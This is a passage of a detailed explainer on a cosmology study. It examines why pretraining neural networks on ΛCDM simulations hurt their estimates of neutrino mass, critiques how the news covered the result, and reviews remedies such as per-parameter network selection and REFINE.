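where P is the number of new ΛCDM runs, S is the number of beyond-ΛCDM runs avoided, and r is how many times more computing each of those takes than a ΛCDM run.

For f(R) gravity, r is about 10, so 2,000 new ΛCDM runs would save computing overall only if they replaced more than 200 f(R) runs, which seems achievable. But 22,000 would have to replace more than 2,200, and the f(R) training set has only about 1,430. For neutrinos, if twice the particles means about twice the computing, 2,000 ΛCDM runs would have to replace more than 1,000 of the 1,400 training runs. For fNL, r is about 1 and the training sets have 700 runs each, so new ΛCDM simulations could not save computing overall in a single project of this size.

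If several projects share the same ΛCDM runs, each needs new simulations only for fine-tuning. The shared runs can serve for neutrinos, altered gravity and any later idea. Bayer had this use in mind when he told Lee that he was looking for methods that would not require "huge new simulation suites for every scenario". But a survey team that needs finer resolution than Quijote provides may have to produce new ΛCDM simulations too, or pretrain on coarser ones and accept a mismatch in resolution as well as in physics.

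An alternative to pretraining is to make each beyond-ΛCDM simulation faster. Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues trained a network to correct quick, approximate f(R) simulations so that they resemble full ones. Once trained, it produces a simulated universe about 1,500 times faster than a full run, so 1,400 of them would take roughly as much computing as one full simulation. The errors in its power spectra are about 1% for the ΛCDM parameters used in training and below 5% for other values. Chance variation at the smallest scales in the JCAP study is only about 0.5%, so a network trained on the corrected simulations could mistake their errors for a physical effect, particularly when the departure from ΛCDM is small.

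## Why did pretraining make the network worse at measuring neutrino mass?

Krishnaraj and colleagues found that pretraining hurt performance when they gave the networks the marked power spectrum and only a few neutrino simulations. In those tests, pretrained networks estimated both Mν and σ8 noticeably worse than networks that started from random weights. The researchers attribute this to a degeneracy between neutrino mass and σ8, which affect some of the same small-scale features of the data. In pretraining, the networks learned to associate those features with σ8, so in fine-tuning they had to unlearn part of that association. This explanation is probably broadly right, but there is less evidence for it than the news coverage suggests, and one detail doesn't fit its simplest version.

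The total error still fell, because gains on other parameters outweighed these losses. A team that checked only the total would have concluded that pretraining was harmless.

The harm was greatest with about 50 fine-tuning simulations and shrank as the number grew. The results at about 50 also depend most on which simulations are chosen, so the exact size of the harm is uncertain.

### How heavier neutrinos imitate a lower σ8

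Fast-moving neutrinos add nothing to small-scale clustering and stream over long distances into the voids, as *Testing modified gravity theories with marked statistics* (2021) explains. A standard rule of thumb gives the resulting drop in small-scale power, compared with a universe that has the same starting ripples and the same total amount of matter but massless neutrinos:

ΔP/P ≈ −8 fν, where fν = Mν / (93.1 eV × Ωm h²).

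Here fν is the neutrinos' share of all matter. About a quarter of the drop comes from dilution. When the neutrinos stay smooth, the fractional variation in density falls by fν, and the power, which depends on the square of that variation, falls by about 2fν. The rest of the drop builds up over billions of years, because smooth neutrinos don't help pull matter into clumps and so the dark and ordinary matter cluster more slowly.

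Take a total neutrino mass of 0.1 electronvolts in Quijote's reference universe, where Ωm is 0.3175 and h is 0.6711:

fν = 0.1 / (93.1 × 0.3175 × 0.6711²) ≈ 0.0075.

Eight times this is 0.06, so small-scale power drops by about 6%. Lowering σ8 by 3% has the same effect, because power is proportional to σ8² and 0.97² is about 0.94. On small scales, a universe with these neutrinos looks much like one with massless neutrinos and a σ8 of 0.81 instead of 0.834.

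This rule is a linear approximation. It assumes that ripples of different sizes grow independently, which stops being true on the smallest scales in the study. It also assumes that neutrinos are a small share of matter, which fails at the edges of the study's parameter ranges. With Mν at 1 electronvolt, Ωm at 0.1 and h at 0.5, neutrinos would make up 43% of matter, and the rule would predict an impossible drop of more than 300%.

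Large scales can in principle distinguish a higher neutrino mass from a lower σ8. Over the longest waves, neutrinos cluster with the rest of the matter, so their mass hardly changes the power there, whereas a lower σ8 reduces it at every scale. But one simulated cube contains only about 70 independent waves longer than roughly 300 megaparsecs/h, so their average power varies by about 12% by chance alone, twice the difference that a network would need to detect.

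In *Detecting Neutrino Mass by Combining Matter Clustering, Halos, and Voids* (2021), Adrian Bayer, who also worked on the JCAP study, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues describe the degeneracy between Mν and σ8 as strong in analyses that rely on the power spectrum or its equivalents. They calculated that adding counts of dark matter clumps by mass and of voids by size to the power spectrum would shrink the error on Mν by a factor of 43, because each of the three summaries mixes up the parameters in a different way. The strength of a degeneracy therefore depends on the summary used as well as on the physics.

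### A model with two signals

A much simpler model than the real networks can show how pretraining does damage. Let s stand for the strength of clumping that σ8 describes, and m for the effect of neutrino mass. The data consist of two numbers:

small-scale signal = s − m

large-scale signal = s + noise

The small-scale signal is precise because the cube contains many short waves, but it mixes the two effects. The large-scale signal depends only on s, but chance variation makes it less precise.

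A network that estimates s has to decide how much weight, w, to put on the small-scale signal, with the remaining 1 − w on the large-scale one. Its error is then

−w m + (1 − w) × noise.

In pretraining, m is zero in every simulation, so the small-scale signal gives s exactly and it is best to put all the weight on it (w = 1). In fine-tuning, m varies between simulations, and any weight left on the small-scale signal biases the estimate of s by w times m. Bayer described the problem to Lee in similar terms, as new physics that "overlaps with directions it has already learned".

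The small-scale signal is s − m, so the natural way to estimate m is to subtract that signal from the estimate of s. Any error in s then causes an equal error in m, which may be why Mν and σ8 got worse together. The dummy node played no part in pretraining, so the network had no earlier association for neutrino mass to unlearn. But that node uses the same hidden layers as the σ8 output, and pretraining had shaped those layers for universes without neutrino mass.

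For example, suppose m has a mean square of 4, the noise has a mean square of 1, and both average zero. The MSE is then 4w² + (1 − w)², which is lowest at w = 0.2.

| Weight on the small-scale signal | MSE for s and for m | Share of m that the estimate captures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (at the end of pretraining) | 4.0 | 0% |
| 0.6 (halfway through the adjustment) | 1.6 | 40% |
| 0.2 (the best possible) | 0.8 | 80% |

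At the start of fine-tuning, the pretrained model attributes the whole effect of neutrinos to weaker clumping. Halfway through the adjustment, its MSE is still twice the minimum. A network that starts from random weights also has to find the right value of w, and with few examples it will miss, but it has no earlier training to bias it toward 1. Pretraining does harm only if this bias adds more error than the rest of pretraining removes.

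The model may also explain why freezing the pretrained layers worked so badly. If those layers pass on only the small-scale signal, no later layer can separate s from m, however many neutrino simulations it trains on. The real frozen layers passed on more than that, but Krishnaraj and colleagues conclude that freezing them held the network too rigidly to ΛCDM, which made negative transfer more severe. The design without dummy nodes did better than the frozen one but still showed more negative transfer than the design with dummy nodes.

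### Why the harm came with few simulations

Fine-tuning on 50 simulations gives a network little opportunity to change. With batches of 32, each pass through the simulations updates the weights only twice. The maximum number of passes therefore gives 2,000 updates, compared with up to 688,000 in pretraining on 22,000 simulations.

The number of examples probably matters more than the number of adjustments. If a network were just a weighted sum of the 79 inputs, gradient descent, the simplest form of training, could change its 79 weights only along directions that the training examples contain. Fifty spectra contain at most 50 independent directions, so at least 29 combinations of weights would stay exactly as pretraining left them, or stay random if the network started from random weights. For Ωm, h and ns, keeping the pretrained values is mostly an advantage, since what the network learned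 about these parameters in ΛCDM remains roughly true. For σ8 and Mν it can be a disadvantage. The study's networks are more complex than this and use a more elaborate training method, so they have no sharp threshold at 79 examples, but the simple case shows how the same leftover weights can improve one estimate and worsen another.

*Why Transfer Learning Fails Under Target Non-Identifiability* (Kobayashi, 2026) analyzes a related problem in linear regression, using a different transfer method, where the new data are too few to determine all the coefficients. Information from the earlier task can fill the gap, but it can also amplify the error. Kobayashi derives a condition for when the error grows, but it depends on the new task's true coefficients, which an analyst doesn't know. Kobayashi therefore proposes a substitute that the analyst can calculate by assuming a limit on how much the two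 tasks differ.

Cosmologists have an advantage here because they can run a few trial simulations to see how each parameter changes the summary, and so where the old and new tasks conflict.

### Why the ordinary power spectrum escaped

Krishnaraj and colleagues say pretraining did no harm with the ordinary power spectrum because that spectrum is not very sensitive to neutrino mass. Adding neutrinos changes little of what the network has to learn about σ8.

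Part of the explanation is that σ8 in Quijote describes the clumping of matter today, after the neutrinos have had their effect. The worked example above kept the starting ripples the same and let the neutrinos weaken the clumping. In the Quijote runs that Bayer and colleagues used, σ8 stays at 0.834 while Mν rises from 0 to 0.4 electronvolts. *Significance of void shape* (2024) contrasts this with another collection of simulations, MassiveNuS, which fixes the strength of the starting ripples instead. In Quijote, a universe with heavier neutrinos has to start with stronger ripples to reach the same σ8. Its small-scale power is then about the same, and most of the difference moves to large scales, where chance variation hides it.

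In the ordinary power spectrum of all matter, small-scale power remains a good indicator of σ8 regardless of neutrino mass. In the model, the small-scale signal is s − c m, where c measures how strongly neutrino mass affects that signal when σ8 is held fixed. The bias is w × c × m, so if c is close to zero, even a network that keeps all its weight on small scales makes little error.

The plotted errors support this reading. With the ordinary power spectrum, the lowest MSE on σ8 is about 0.0002, a typical error of 0.014. Massara and colleagues calculated that the smallest possible error on σ8 from one simulated box is 0.013 for a map of all matter and 0.080 for a map of only dark and ordinary matter. The networks evidently used the map of all matter, and they came close to the limit for σ8 despite learning almost nothing about Mν.

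The marked power spectrum responds to neutrino mass even at fixed σ8. Massara and colleagues estimated that, for the map of all matter, its errors could be as small as 0.017 electronvolts for Mν and 0.0019 for σ8. The mark gives more weight to voids. It also makes the values at different wavenumbers less dependent on one another, so small scales keep adding information after they have stopped doing so in the ordinary power spectrum. In *What does the Marked Power Spectrum Measure?*, Philcox, Massara and Spergel (2020) found that the mark also helps by linking the large-scale part of the spectrum to departures from a Gaussian pattern that normally show up only on small scales.

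The networks' errors were far above these limits. The lowest plotted MSE on Mν with the marked power spectrum is about 0.03, a typical error of 0.17 electronvolts, or ten times the theoretical minimum. The comparison is a little unfair, because the minimum applies to small changes around a single reference universe and the networks had to handle a wide range of universes. But the gap means that the marked power spectrum, unlike the ordinary one, still held plenty of unused information about neutrino mass, so pretraining could have improved the estimates, but it made them worse.

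Pretraining therefore causes harm under two conditions: two effects are degenerate, and the summary can separate them, but only through a different combination of features from the one that worked in ΛCDM. If the data cannot separate the effects at all, a pretrained network and a new one both fail, as they did with fR0. The second condition is awkward for cosmologists, because they develop new summaries to separate such effects.

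Krishnaraj and colleagues expect transfer to be easier with galaxy clustering and gravitational lensing, which are less sensitive to neutrino mass. They are probably right, but it would be easier partly because those data contain less information about neutrinos. The advantage of the marked power spectrum may also be smaller outside simulations of pure matter. *The constraining power of the Marked Power Spectrum* (2024) calculated how much it could add on larger scales, where theory is more reliable. Combining it with the ordinary power spectrum worked no better than the established combination of the power spectrum and the bispectrum, which measures how triplets of waves are related.

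### What the SHAP analysis found

The most direct evidence for unlearning comes from SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among the players. For a given spectrum, SHAP starts from the network's average output, reveals the 79 input values one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. These changes depend on the order in which the values are revealed, so the rule averages them over all possible orders. There are too many orders to try, so programs approximate the average.

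The contributions add up to the difference between the network's output for that spectrum and its average output. For a network that is just a weighted sum of independent inputs, the contribution of input i is

φi = wi (xi − x̄i),

where wi is its weight and x̄i is its average value. If an input has a weight of 2 and is 0.1 above its average, it contributes +0.2. A positive contribution from a high value means that the network treats more power at that wavenumber as a sign of a larger parameter.

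Krishnaraj and colleagues compared a network pretrained on 22,000 ΛCDM simulations with one fine-tuned on 50 neutrino simulations, both using the marked power spectrum. In the pretrained network, small scales contributed substantially to the estimate of σ8, and high power at those scales raised it. After fine-tuning, high small-scale power raised the estimate of Mν and lowered the estimate of σ8, which relied more on large scales than before. The estimate of Ωm depended less on small scales, but its pattern of dependence on large scales stayed much the same.

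This fits the idea that a small-scale cue for σ8 became a cue for neutrino mass, but the directions are odd. According to the paper, neutrino mass suppresses small-scale power. If nothing else mattered, high power should lower the estimate of Mν, as the model above also predicts.

One way to resolve this is to suppose that, at fixed σ8, the marked power rises with neutrino mass on all scales, and fastest on small ones. The mark depends on density too, so the marked power spectrum need not respond in the same direction as the ordinary one. For example, let

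small-scale signal = s + 2m

large-scale signal = s + m + noise.

Ignoring noise, m equals the small-scale signal minus the large-scale signal, and s equals twice the large-scale signal minus the small-scale signal. High small-scale power therefore raises the estimate of m and lowers the estimate of s, which matches the SHAP results. This explanation is only a possibility, because the 2025 text doesn't show how the marked power spectrum changes with Mν when σ8 is fixed. A plot made from existing Quijote runs would settle the question. Alternatively, the network may have learned a partly accidental rule because it was fine-tuned on only 50 simulations.

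SHAP also has limits as evidence for negative transfer. It describes how a network uses its inputs, but not whether that use is correct. Neighboring values of the spectrum tend to rise and fall together, so the division of credit among them is partly arbitrary. The comparison also lacks a control. A network trained from scratch on the same 50 neutrino simulations might show the same pattern, since any network that measures both parameters has to use small scales differently from one that measures only σ8. A harmful effect of pretraining would appear as a difference between the pretrained network and that control, shrinking as the number of simulations grows. The published analysis shows that the network's use of small scales changed a great deal, which makes negative transfer plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the extra error came from an incomplete change.

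### The test without small scales

ScienceBlog reported in June 2026 that the team removed the small scales to see whether the harm would disappear, and that "the confusion melts away". It called the result about as clear as evidence in cosmology usually gets. The 2025 version of the study doesn't include this test, and ScienceBlog gives no numbers, cutoff scale or comparison with a network trained from scratch.

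If the result is as described, it supports the claim that the problem lies in the small scales, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Removing the small scales also removes much of the information about neutrino mass. In the first version of the model, dropping the small-scale signal leaves only s + noise, which contains nothing about m. Pretraining can't worsen an estimate that is already no better than a guess, so the harm would disappear because the network could no longer measure m. To distinguish this from a real improvement, it would help to know the error on Mν of the network trained from scratch, before and after the cut, and the effect of removing an equal number of large-scale values. A cut at k = 0.2, for instance, would remove 48 of the 79 values.

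Philcox and colleagues found that the mark brings small-scale information into the large-scale part of the spectrum, so a cut in k doesn't remove all the influence of small scales. To remove all of it, the researchers would have to smooth the density map before applying the mark.

Removing the small scales would also not rule out another explanation, that the ΛCDM and neutrino runs started from different approximations. This mismatch is likely to matter most on small scales, so the cut would hide it just as it would hide a physical degeneracy. Bayer and colleagues avoided the problem when they calculated the effect of neutrino mass, by comparing the neutrino runs with 500 massless runs that started from the same approximation. The mismatch is probably too small to explain the harm by itself, since neutrino masses of up to 1 electronvolt change the data far more.

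## Did the study show that AI misses new physics?

The study did not show that AI misses new physics in the sense that most headlines suggest. Krishnaraj and colleagues showed that pretraining a network on ΛCDM can make it worse at measuring an effect that it later learns from labeled examples. They did not test whether a network would detect an effect that was absent from its training. Their result gives some reason to worry about that case, but it doesn't measure the risk.

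### Measuring an effect and noticing one

The fine-tuning data gave the true parameter values for every simulated universe, including its neutrino mass, fR0 or fNL. The network had an output for each new parameter, so it always returned a value for neutrino mass and could not indicate that a universe fitted none of the models it was trained on. The networks estimated parameter values and did not sort universes into classes, although Tech Times reports that they "misclassify" neutrino mass as clumping.

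To detect new physics, an analyst needs a threshold above which an estimate counts as evidence against ΛCDM. A false positive is a ΛCDM universe whose estimate is above the threshold, and a false negative is a universe with new physics whose estimate is below it. According to Particle.news' *Transfer Learning Cuts Simulation Costs, Risks Masking New Physics*, pretraining "can produce false negatives for genuine new-physics signals". The 2025 version of the study sets no threshold and gives no false-negative rate.

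The MSE is not a substitute for that rate. For universes with the same true value,

MSE = bias² + variance,

where the bias is the average error and the variance measures the scatter around that average. An analyst can often correct for bias by moving the threshold, but can't correct for scatter.

The simple model of negative transfer described earlier shows how much this matters. In that model, a network puts a weight w on the small-scale signal, and pretraining leaves w too high. The estimate of the neutrino effect m works out to

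(1 − w) × (m + noise).

A weight that is too high shrinks every estimate by the same factor, including those for universes where m is zero. Suppose the analyst runs each network on ΛCDM universes and sets its threshold so that 5% of the estimates exceed it. The threshold then shrinks along with the estimates. The table shows how often each network would miss a universe with m = 2, assuming Gaussian noise with a variance of 1.

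| Weight on the small-scale signal | MSE | Missed, with a threshold set for each network | Missed, with the best network's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the best possible) | 0.8 | 36% | 36% |
| 0.6 (halfway through the adjustment) | 1.6 | 36% | 90% |
| 1.0 (at the end of pretraining) | 4.0 | 100% | 100% |

Halfway through the adjustment, the network has twice the minimum MSE but misses no more universes than the best network if the analyst sets a separate threshold for it. An analyst who used its estimates without correcting them would miss far more. In the real networks, pretraining may have added scatter as well as bias, and the published errors don't separate the two.

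The researchers could find out with existing simulations. They set aside about 4,900 ΛCDM runs for testing, and could pass these through a fine-tuned network to choose a threshold. They could then count how many neutrino universes fall below it, and repeat the count for a network trained from scratch. The ΛCDM and neutrino runs started from different approximations, so the researchers should also check the threshold on runs with massless neutrinos that started the same way as the neutrino runs.

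None of these networks would detect realistic neutrino masses well, with or without pretraining. The lowest typical error on the total neutrino mass, Mν, was about 0.17 electronvolts. If the errors were Gaussian, unbiased and equally large at every mass, a 5% false-positive rate would require a detection threshold of about 0.28 electronvolts. The network would then miss about 90% of universes with a total mass of 0.06 electronvolts, the smallest that oscillation experiments allow. The estimates of fR0 were close to guessing, so a detector built on them would also miss most of the altered-gravity universes, and pretraining caused neither failure.

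The journal version probably doesn't change this. ScienceBlog describes an extra test that removes small scales, but this test also concerns how well a network separates neutrino mass from σ8. Neither that report nor SISSA Medialab's *AI Learned the Rules of the Universe and That Became a Problem* (SciTechDaily, 2026) mentions a detection test, or networks that return a range of plausible values instead of a single estimate. Such a range would help because it could show that the data are consistent with two explanations.

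### The case for a broader warning

Krishnaraj and colleagues warn that pretraining may "bias representations", meaning it can tie the features a network extracts from the data too closely to ΛCDM. They see this as a risk for physics foundation models in general. Krishnaraj said in the press release that the negative transfer "is not random", and Bayer made the same point to Lee. If the cause is a physical degeneracy, it does not depend on the details of one small network, and the same problem should recur wherever a new effect looks much like a familiar one and a network has few examples to learn the difference from.

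Such resemblances may be common in the search for new physics. ΛCDM fits most current data well, so cosmologists would probably have already noticed a large effect that didn't resemble a change in one of its parameters. Any undiscovered effects are more likely to be small or to resemble such a change.

The harm may also have been severe in the worst case. With the marked power spectrum, the highest plotted MSE on Mν was about 0.08, which is as bad as guessing. That value is probably for the pretrained network with the fewest neutrino simulations. If so, that network learned almost nothing about neutrino mass from roughly 50 labeled examples, even though the marked power spectrum is sensitive to it.

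A network trained with no examples of the new physics would have no way to measure the new effect, but this would not be negative transfer. Negative transfer means that a pretrained network does worse than one trained from scratch on the new physics, and nobody can train that second network without simulations of the new physics. Any network trained only on ΛCDM would have to describe an unfamiliar universe in terms of ΛCDM parameters. A traditional analysis that fits only those parameters has the same weakness when the new effect closely resembles the effect of changing one of them. Physicists have other methods for finding effects they did not anticipate, such as anomaly searches. In 2024 the ATLAS collaboration reported that an anomaly search of real collider data found no significant deviation, according to Physics World.

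Tech Times extends the warning to any science that uses a foundation model to look beyond a standard theory, including particle physics at the Large Hadron Collider. *Why Transfer Learning Fails Under Target Non-Identifiability* gives this some theoretical support by describing a similar failure in linear regression, outside cosmology. But the JCAP study did not test particle physics, and the f(R) results showed that a resemblance between two effects is not enough to cause harm.

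### The case for a narrow reading

The researchers tried five combinations of new physics and summary. When they used dummy nodes, pretraining did clear harm in only one. There, it worsened the estimates of two of the six parameters, and only when the training set was small. The pretrained network caught up as the number of neutrino simulations grew, so it had not permanently lost the ability to measure neutrino mass.

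The harm also depended on the network's design and was worst when the researchers froze the pretrained layers. *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (Xu et al., 2026) reports a design that consistently protected performance in tests on images, text and tables. Those tests suggest the harm is avoidable, though they don't show that the design would work for neutrino mass.

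Finding harm in only one of the five cases is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the other four were poor tests of it. The harmful case was the only one in which the summary was sensitive to the new physics while the ΛCDM parameters also varied. One such test can't show whether the result is typical.

The other weakness is that teams use transfer learning because their training sets are small. A team with 50 neutrino simulations has the most to gain from pretraining but also runs the greatest risk, while a team with 1,400 has little need for it. Even if nobody should announce a discovery based on 50 simulations, a team might use a small set to decide which ideas deserve a larger one, and a poor estimate could lead it to drop a good idea.

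The narrow reading therefore better describes what the researchers found. The broader reading is a plausible hypothesis, and the study provides one good example of it. To test it, researchers would need several more summaries sensitive to new physics, some with strong degeneracies and some without.

### How the claim changed in the news

The abstract of the 2025 version ends with the warning that pretraining "may also hinder learning new physics". The networks learned in the machine-learning sense, by training on examples, but a general reader can easily take "learning new physics" to mean discovering it.

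SciTechDaily's account follows the press release closely and repeats its mistaken reference to JSTAT. It correctly describes the confusion between neutrino mass and σ8, and adds that the pretrained network had trouble with it "initially". But its introduction says AI can depend so heavily on its training that it "struggles to recognize genuinely new phenomena", and recognizing a phenomenon is a different task from estimating its size.

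An analogy in several of the reports probably added to the confusion. It compares the network to a medical student who has read an introductory textbook and then meets a rare disease that looks like a common one. The analogy illustrates well how earlier knowledge can mislead, but the student has to make a diagnosis, possibly without having seen the disease before. The network had at least 50 labeled cases and only had to estimate how severe each one was.

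Other outlets went further. Dataconomy attributes the claim that AI may "overlook genuinely novel phenomena" to the study itself. Lee writes that the AI missed potential clues to physics beyond the standard model, which is stronger than anything in Bayer's quoted remarks. Some headlines in SISSA Medialab's press review warn of "blind spots" and "missing new physics". InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Штучний інтелект прискорює пошук нових законів Всесвіту* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that networks literally lose the ability to notice entirely new laws of physics, but the experiment provides no evidence for this.

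Some of the coverage was more careful. The Russian report *ИИ ускорил проверку альтернативных моделей Вселенной... но есть одно «но»* (Открытые системы, 2026) explains that a network first learns to estimate parameters from simulations, and that researchers can then use its estimates from telescope data to see whether the universe departs from ΛCDM. This is a fair description of how a better estimate could contribute to a discovery, but the JCAP study covers only the first step.

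There are also plain factual errors in the coverage:

- Particle.news lists evolving dark energy among the models used for fine-tuning, and leaves out primordial non-Gaussianity. The mistake may come from the background to the story, since SciTechDaily names evolving dark energy as one of the ideas that motivate such research. The neutrino runs did vary w, and at a value of −0.7 dark energy would have been about 1.9 times as dense when distances in the universe were half what they are today. But the networks in the 2025 version did not estimate w.
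- The News International's *Scientists say AI can find new Physics faster but not without risks* (2026) refers to "dark energy particles", but dark energy in ΛCDM does not consist of particles.
- Tech Times reports that a pretrained network with a few hundred simulations matched one trained from scratch on several thousand. No beyond-ΛCDM training set in the 2025 version had more than about 1,430.
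- Developments Today turns the reduction in the number of simulations into a 90% cut in computing cost, which would leave out the cost of pretraining, and counts SISSA Medialab among the research institutions. It also says that performance fell when the new physics was very different from ΛCDM. The researchers' explanation is nearly the opposite, because they trace the harm to an effect that closely resembles a change in σ8. The article attributes remarks about forgetting to Bayer that do not appear in the press release, so they are not reliable evidence of his views.

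## Is unlearning old physics the remedy?

Erasing what a network learned about ΛCDM is probably not the remedy. In the 2025 version of the study, Krishnaraj and colleagues use "unlearn" to describe something that fine-tuning has to do anyway, and they test no method for making a network forget. Most of what a network learns from ΛCDM is still true in a universe with massive neutrinos, so erasing all of it would remove useful knowledge along with the harmful. Machine-learning researchers have proposed other ways to limit negative transfer. Some look well suited to the neutrino problem, but only the three network designs in the study have results for it.

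### What "unlearn" means

Krishnaraj and colleagues use "unlearning" to mean the correction a pretrained network must make when part of the small-scale signal it attributes to σ8 is actually due to Mν. Ordinary fine-tuning makes this correction without a special step. The need for it is a drawback of pretraining, because a network that starts from random weights has no such attribution to correct.

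The study doesn't support the advice that news coverage drew from this drawback, as in ScienceBlog's headline "To Find New Physics, an AI First Has to Forget the Old". Its networks corrected the old cue while they learned the new effect, and they didn't need to forget most of the old physics.

Machine unlearning is a separate field of research that develops ways to remove the influence of chosen training data, such as private or harmful material, from a finished model. These methods are poorly suited to the neutrino problem. Perfectly removing the influence of every ΛCDM simulation would leave a network with random weights, which is the study's baseline. Removing only some of the simulations wouldn't help either, because the rest contain the same link between small-scale power and σ8, which is correct in any universe with massless neutrinos.

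The journal version probably doesn't add an unlearning method. Yamamoto and Bayer (2026), in *FastPM*, cite it for extending transfer learning beyond ΛCDM and for the danger of degeneracies, but mention no such method, although Bayer is an author of both papers.

### Why the three designs differed

The network with dummy nodes did best overall, the one given new random outputs after pretraining did worse, and the one with frozen layers and a new head did worst. Krishnaraj and colleagues chose dummy nodes because earlier research suggested that spare units make a network easier to adapt. The gap between dummy nodes and new random outputs is still hard to explain, because the dummy nodes learn nothing in pretraining.

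Weight decay may be the reason. During pretraining, it multiplies each of the dummy node's weights by slightly less than 1 at every update, and nothing counteracts the shrinkage. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01, for example, the weights would halve after about 69,000 updates and fall to a thousandth of their original size after 688,000. An output with weights near zero returns 0.5 for every universe, which is the best guess without information about the parameter. It also sends almost no error signal back to the hidden layers at first, so fine-tuning starts without disturbing them.

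New random weights would instead produce a different arbitrary value of Mν for each universe. The resulting errors would change the hidden layers before the new output had learned anything, and could damage features useful for the other parameters. Researchers often give a new output layer a learning rate ten times that of the pretrained layers to keep it from learning too slowly, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in *Catastrophic Forgetting Meets Negative Transfer*. The 2025 version of the JCAP study mentions only one learning-rate range for fine-tuning.

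This explanation depends on how much weight decay Optuna chose, which the 2025 version doesn't report. With almost none, the two designs would be nearly identical, and the gap could be due to chance differences between their pretraining runs. A simple test would be to start the new outputs at zero instead of at random values. If the gap disappeared, the starting weights would be the cause.

The frozen design is easier to understand, because its head can't recover information that pretraining left out of the ten numbers it receives. It kept up with the others below about 100 simulations, probably because a head with ten inputs has much less to learn. If the head were a weighted sum, it would need 11 numbers for each parameter, counting a constant, whereas a weighted sum of the full spectrum would need 80. Fifty simulations can determine 11 numbers but not 80. As the training set grows, this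 advantage fades and the missing information matters more.

The plots comparing all three designs also show a wider range of errors than those for the dummy nodes and baseline alone. For the ordinary power spectrum, the Mν axis extends to about 0.095, above the guessing level of 0.082. At least one of the alternative designs therefore seems to have done worse than guessing in some tests, probably because it fit random variation in a small training set.

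The 2022 survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* describes how methods that reuse pretrained knowledge more aggressively tend to gain more when transfer works and lose more when it doesn't. Freezing was the most aggressive form of reuse in the JCAP study, but it brought the larger loss without a larger gain.

### Using a different network for each parameter

One remedy that needs no new method is to train both a pretrained network and a baseline on the same neutrino simulations, then use whichever has the lower validation error for each parameter. A team would probably take Ωm, h and ns from the pretrained network, and σ8 and Mν from the baseline. Training a second network of this size takes very little computing compared with running simulations.

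This would remove most of the harm to the Mν estimate but couldn't make it better than the baseline's. The choice could also be wrong if the validation set were small, and estimates from separate networks might not fit together well. Still, a more elaborate remedy is worth using only if it does better.

The approach works only if the team checks each parameter. *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units* (2021) reports the same problem in labeling words. Fine-tuning improved overall accuracy in every test, but it also mislabeled some words that a network trained from scratch had labeled correctly. The paper calls this hidden negative transfer. Its method adds randomly initialized units beside the pretrained ones to give the network some capacity that pretraining hasn't shaped.

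The search for settings can hide harm in the same way. If Optuna chooses settings by total error, it can favor those that preserve Ωm, h and ns even if they slow the correction of σ8 and Mν. Giving Mν more weight in both the validation error and the MSE used for training might reduce the harm but increase the errors in the other parameters.

### Adding a new path beside the frozen one

REFINE (residual feature integration), which Xu et al. presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, comes with a mathematical guarantee. It keeps the pretrained layers frozen but adds a second, trainable network that receives the original data. In the version that Xu et al. analyze, the estimate is

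g(x) = v · f(x) + u h(x),

where x is the input, f(x) is the list of frozen features and h(x) is the output of the new network. Training adjusts h and the weights v and u. If the frozen features are good, h only has to learn a small correction. If they are useless, h can learn the whole task from the data.

Xu et al. prove a limit on the average squared error beyond what noise makes unavoidable. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and with the new network's size matched to the difficulty of the correction, the limit is

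ρ^(2d/(2β+d)) × n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n.

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs, p is the number of frozen features, and β describes how smooth the true relationship is. ρ measures the error of the best weighted sum of the frozen features. The limit falls almost as fast as 1/n when ρ is small, and at the standard rate for learning from scratch when ρ is large.

The proof assumes that the true relationship is smooth and bounded, that the noise is Gaussian and independent of the input, and that training finds the best fit to the examples. The uncertainty in a parameter given a power spectrum doesn't have to be Gaussian or independent of the spectrum. The proof also guarantees only how fast errors fall as examples are added, so a REFINE network could still have a somewhat larger error than one trained from scratch at any particular number of examples.

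It therefore guarantees little for a team with 50 neutrino simulations. With 79 inputs and β close to 2, the first term falls as n^(−0.048), so increasing the simulations from 50 to 1,400 would reduce it by only about 15%. Real networks learn faster than this worst case because power spectra vary in only a few main ways. The experiments are better evidence of how REFINE performs in practice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in five of them.

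| Pretraining task → new task | No transfer | Small network on frozen features | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos in 100 classes → photos in 10 classes | 56.6 | 38.2 | 54.4 |
| Photos in 10 classes → photos from another collection | 48.7 | 49.3 | 53.4 |
| Handwritten digits → digits from another collection | 62.1 | 61.9 | 70.0 |
| Reviews of DVDs → reviews of electronics | 68.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
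| Photos with 80% of labels scrambled → the same kind of photos with correct labels | 56.6 | 18.5 | 56.6 |

The middle column shows results for roughly the same design as the frozen network in the JCAP study. That design lost a lot of accuracy when pretraining fitted the new task badly, and REFINE recovered nearly all of it. On naturally different datasets, REFINE was more accurate than no transfer in six of the seven tests. It was about two percentage points less accurate in the other test, shown in the first row, so REFINE reduces the risk of negative transfer but doesn't eliminate it.

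In another test, Xu et al. used scGPT, a model pretrained on gene activity in individual cells, to identify regions of a lymph node. This test is closer to the neutrino problem because the pretraining data lacked something essential, the position of each cell, which the new data included. With 1,000 labeled cells, small networks on scGPT's frozen features scored 0.24 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, a network trained from scratch on the positions scored about 0.47, and REFINE scored about 0.52. Neutrino mass is harder to separate because, unlike position, it isn't an entirely new input but changes the same 79 numbers that the cosmology network already uses to estimate σ8.

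For neutrinos, a REFINE network would combine the ten frozen ΛCDM features with a new network that receives the full marked power spectrum. In the simple model of negative transfer described earlier, pretraining leaves only the small-scale signal, s − m. The new network would restore the large-scale signal, s + noise, which is needed to separate the neutrino effect m from the clumping s. But it would have only 50 simulations to learn from, as the baseline does. The combined network could realistically match the baseline on σ8 and Mν and keep the gains on the other parameters.

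A team could try REFINE on the existing simulations with very little computing because the JCAP networks are so small. The part that REFINE trains can also be small. In one of Xu et al.'s experiments, it had about 5% as many weights as the frozen model.

### Resetting part of the network

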